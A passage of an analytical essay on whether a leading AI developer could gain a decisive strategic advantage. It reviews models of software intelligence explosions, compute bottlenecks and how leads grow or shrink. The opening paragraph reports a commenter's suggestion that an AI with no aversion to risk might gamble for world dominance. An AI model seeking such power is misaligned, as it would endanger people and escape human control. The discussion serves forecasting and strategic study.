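A leader may also fail to use its lead. Commenters on Katja Grace's post about this part of the book argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had atomic bombs. One thought a few early strikes and a growing stockpile might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third thought that the United States would not have accepted an even chance of destruction for an even chance of dominance, but that an AI with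 no aversion to risk might.

### A small team against the world economy

Christiano estimated that if the first team had a billion-dollar budget, it would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then be equivalent to $10 trillion a year, which he noted in the comments on Grace's post is still a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

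One reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could overpower a few armies or steal what others made. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. His one exception was that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 per cent. A slow change of this kind wouldn't matter much, because others would see it coming.

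Both parts of this reply look different in 2026. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, so a 200-fold gain would take it to the same $10 trillion. But investors and governments have noticed that AI research is valuable, which makes a sudden revaluation less likely.

### Why a lead shrinks when everyone speeds up

In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a soft takeoff could give one team a decisive advantage. He pictured a soft takeoff as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough to take over the world during and after the real Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff, and leads of that length are fairly common. Kokotajlo thought nobody took over the world in the Industrial Revolution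 because rivals had decades to copy ideas from an entire economy, whereas a company in a soft takeoff would have to keep its ideas secret for only a few years, or even months.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader needs 3,000 such ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace.

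Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research helps both projects, like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. A long lead is therefore hard to keep when progress comes from many organisations. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

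A reader asked whether the lead should be measured in ideas rather than time, in which case a shrinking lead in time would not hurt the leader. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be a better model. Another suggested that leaks and spying depend on people, who won't speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough.

The balance between a team's own ideas and everyone else's may change when AI does the research. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which a system begins to drive most of its own improvement. Before that point, as Grace observed, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After it, the leading team depends much less on progress made elsewhere.

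### Faster progress on the same chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens if AI takes over all the work of improving AI while the stock of chips stays the same. AI progress would then have to come from software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. If that progress kept accelerating, it would become a software intelligence explosion.

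Whether it accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI research. If r is above 1, this extra research more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, it takes longer. In the model, the length of each doubling changes by this factor:

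time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is defined so that doubling the number of AI researchers makes research 2^p times as fast. If p is one half, each doubling takes 16 per cent less time than the one before when r is 2, and 41 per cent more when r is one half.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates values for the model. The model starts when a developer has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. Forethought expects software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. Its range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and it gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress will then accelerate.

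Software cannot improve forever, so the model lowers r with each doubling until it reaches zero at a limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 36 doublings away, r falls by 1/30 with each doubling and reaches 1 after six. Progress accelerates until software is 64 times as efficient as it was at the start, then slows down.

Forethought ran many simulations with different values and got these rough probabilities:

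| Overall AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 60% | 40% |
| Ten years or more | 20% | 10% |

The model assumes that software and computing have each produced half of recent progress. Matching three years of overall progress with software alone therefore requires six years of software progress at the old pace. At eight times that pace, it would take nine months, even if nothing accelerates further. Doing it in four months would require an average of 18 times the old pace.

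These estimates assume that the developer never pauses to check that its AIs are safe or to let people understand what the AIs have done. They also leave out new chips, which would speed up progress. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures, especially the distance to the limit, which is largely a guess.

Training time is another obstacle. If every new model takes three months to train, a developer can finish only one in four months. Forethought replies that better algorithms also shorten training, so a developer can use part of each gain to train the next model faster. When Forethought included this in its simulations, its main conclusion stayed the same.

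### Four months ahead, or three years

Suppose two developers have equal chips and learn nothing from each other, and the second automates its research four months after the first. Each makes three years of progress in the four months after it automates, then returns to the old pace. The table shows each developer's progress since automating, in months at the old pace.

| Months since the leader automated research | Leader | Follower | Gap |
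|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The follower reaches each level of ability four months after the leader, but the leader is briefly three years' worth of progress ahead. Forethought notes that three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from ChatGPT. After eight months the gap in ability is back to what it was at the start, unless the leader has used the time to do something the follower can't undo.

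A follower two weeks behind would never be more than four and a half months of progress behind. If the lags of early 2026 still held, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would go through the burst more or less together. A Chinese developer five to eight months behind would begin after they had finished, more than three years of progress behind. The gaps within the front group could be larger if progress accelerates during the burst, because the last two weeks could then bring far more progress than the first two.

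### Whether the growth assumptions hold

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion scientifically implausible. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that growth slows when one necessary input runs short, and that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the computing and software behind it. He thinks a prediction of long-lasting, very rapid growth needs equally strong evidence.

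Forethought's model already lets ideas get harder to find, through r, so the disagreement on that point is about the value of r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that r is really two numbers, the return on efficiency (how much research AI does with each chip) and the return on capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

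Efficiency alone isn't enough, because more copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on one task can only partly make up for a lack of work on another. At the degree of substitution the paper uses, an AI that can do half of all research tasks raises research output at most sixfold, however many copies run, and one that can do 90 per cent raises it at most about 370-fold. Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more tasks.

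Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49 per cent of the simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, on which published estimates differ widely. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates, but it happened in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

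According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI probably isn't yet improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating. By the paper's rough calculation, sustained acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained about 16 points. That is 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive, and the engineers' estimate is probably too high. The productivity gain per point does seem to be rising, so the paper doesn't rule out a sustained acceleration soon.

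It also describes how progress might come in spurts. Suppose training depends on two algorithms that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one a thousand times as efficient would only about halve the total. A leader could progress quickly for a while on the parts of research that are easy to check, then slow down while a follower made the same gains.

### Experiments need chips

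Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a chip can't do both at once. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher may get by with fewer or smaller tests, but it may take a large training run to tell whether some ideas work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, labour and computing can largely replace each other, and when it is below 1, a shortage of either soon holds research back.

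Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this formula for research effort F, where K is computing for research, L is labour and γ is the weight given to computing:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what a thousandfold increase in labour would do if both inputs had equal weight. When σ is 1, as Forethought's model assumes, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

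| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour and 10 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times the research | 350 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 20 times |

Extra chips for experiments hardly matter in the top row but matter more than almost anything else in the bottom row. If a thousand times the labour only doubled the pace of software progress, a four-month lead would amount to at most eight months of progress at the original pace.

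Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the developers used far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

But frontier models also grew, so a realistic test took more computing than before. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each developer could run. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

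The two results point in opposite directions, and the data, with only 27 observations, are too limited to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every developer always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's total in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips is possible only if each discovery makes further ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have started an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible.

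### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers could ease a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each AI model or human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. The study measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt, or how much the human needed to match the model.

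The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If that trend applied to real frontier research, having a model four months newer would help as much as having 2.5 times as many chips for experiments.

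New models reached a good solution much sooner, but their final scores improved much more slowly. The scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration, so four months of progress raised them by only about 21 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas. None contained a major component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

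The problems suited AI in some ways, since each had a clear score that a program could calculate quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The test also used one chip at a time, so it shows that a good experimenter can finish sooner on the same chip, but it doesn't prove that a company could manage with half as many.

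When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better choice of experiments would by itself produce runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the trend from small, tidy problems carries over to frontier research.

### How long an explosion could last

Ege Erdil, who used to help run Epoch AI, is among the best-known sceptics. He and Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why general AI might take another three decades. Forethought reports that in 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion could make algorithms more than ten times as efficient, whereas Forethought expected a gain of at least several orders of magnitude.

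This disagreement affects how much a lead is worth. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about one year of ordinary progress. A leader that went through the whole explosion alone would be roughly a year ahead if the gain were tenfold and three years ahead if it were thousandfold. Rivals would find the three-year lead much harder to match with more chips or better products.

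The sceptics' dates have moved closer to the optimists', but they still differ. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Two weeks before the debate, Patel had said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

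### The same AI on different numbers of chips

Suppose two teams automate their research on the same day with the same AI, but one has ten times as many chips. The larger team can run ten times as many AI researchers and give each of them as many experiments as the other team does. By Whitfill and Wu's formula, it does ten times as much research whatever the value of σ. A shortage of experiments slows both teams but doesn't help the smaller one catch up.

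Ten times the research may produce less than ten times the progress, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. Forethought and Tadepalli describe this with an exponent, λ, so that k times the research gives k^λ times the progress. The table shows how long the smaller team takes to make the improvements the larger team makes in four months, if the teams share nothing.

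| Smaller team's chips | No duplication (λ = 1) | Heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 8 months | 5.7 months |
| 36% as many | 11 months | 6.7 months |
| A tenth as many | 40 months | 12.6 months |

The middle row uses the ratio between SpaceXAI and OpenAI at the end of 2025. These times don't depend on r, because both teams go through the same stages at different speeds. The result resembles that of Shulman's 2008 equation, with an allowance for wasted effort. Teams that arrive together therefore don't stay level if their chips are unequal, and even a modest difference can put one team several months ahead.

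A smaller team might make up for having fewer chips by having a better model. The trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's efficiency results suggests that a four-month lead would nearly offset the disadvantage of running experiments on 36 per cent as many chips. But the larger team could still run more AI researchers, and the smaller team would lose its advantage once its methods leaked. If both teams eventually reached the limits of software, their AI would be equally good again, and the larger team could still run more copies.

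The smaller team could try to rent more chips, but rents may rise just when it needs them. Patel suspects that smarter AI will push rents up, because each chip will earn more for whoever uses it. If one H100 could do the work of a software engineer paid $200,000 a year, an hour on it would be worth about $23, while the median advertised price in October 2026 was $3.53 an hour. Teams that had booked chips in advance would keep their lower price, as in early 2026, and newcomers would pay the higher one.
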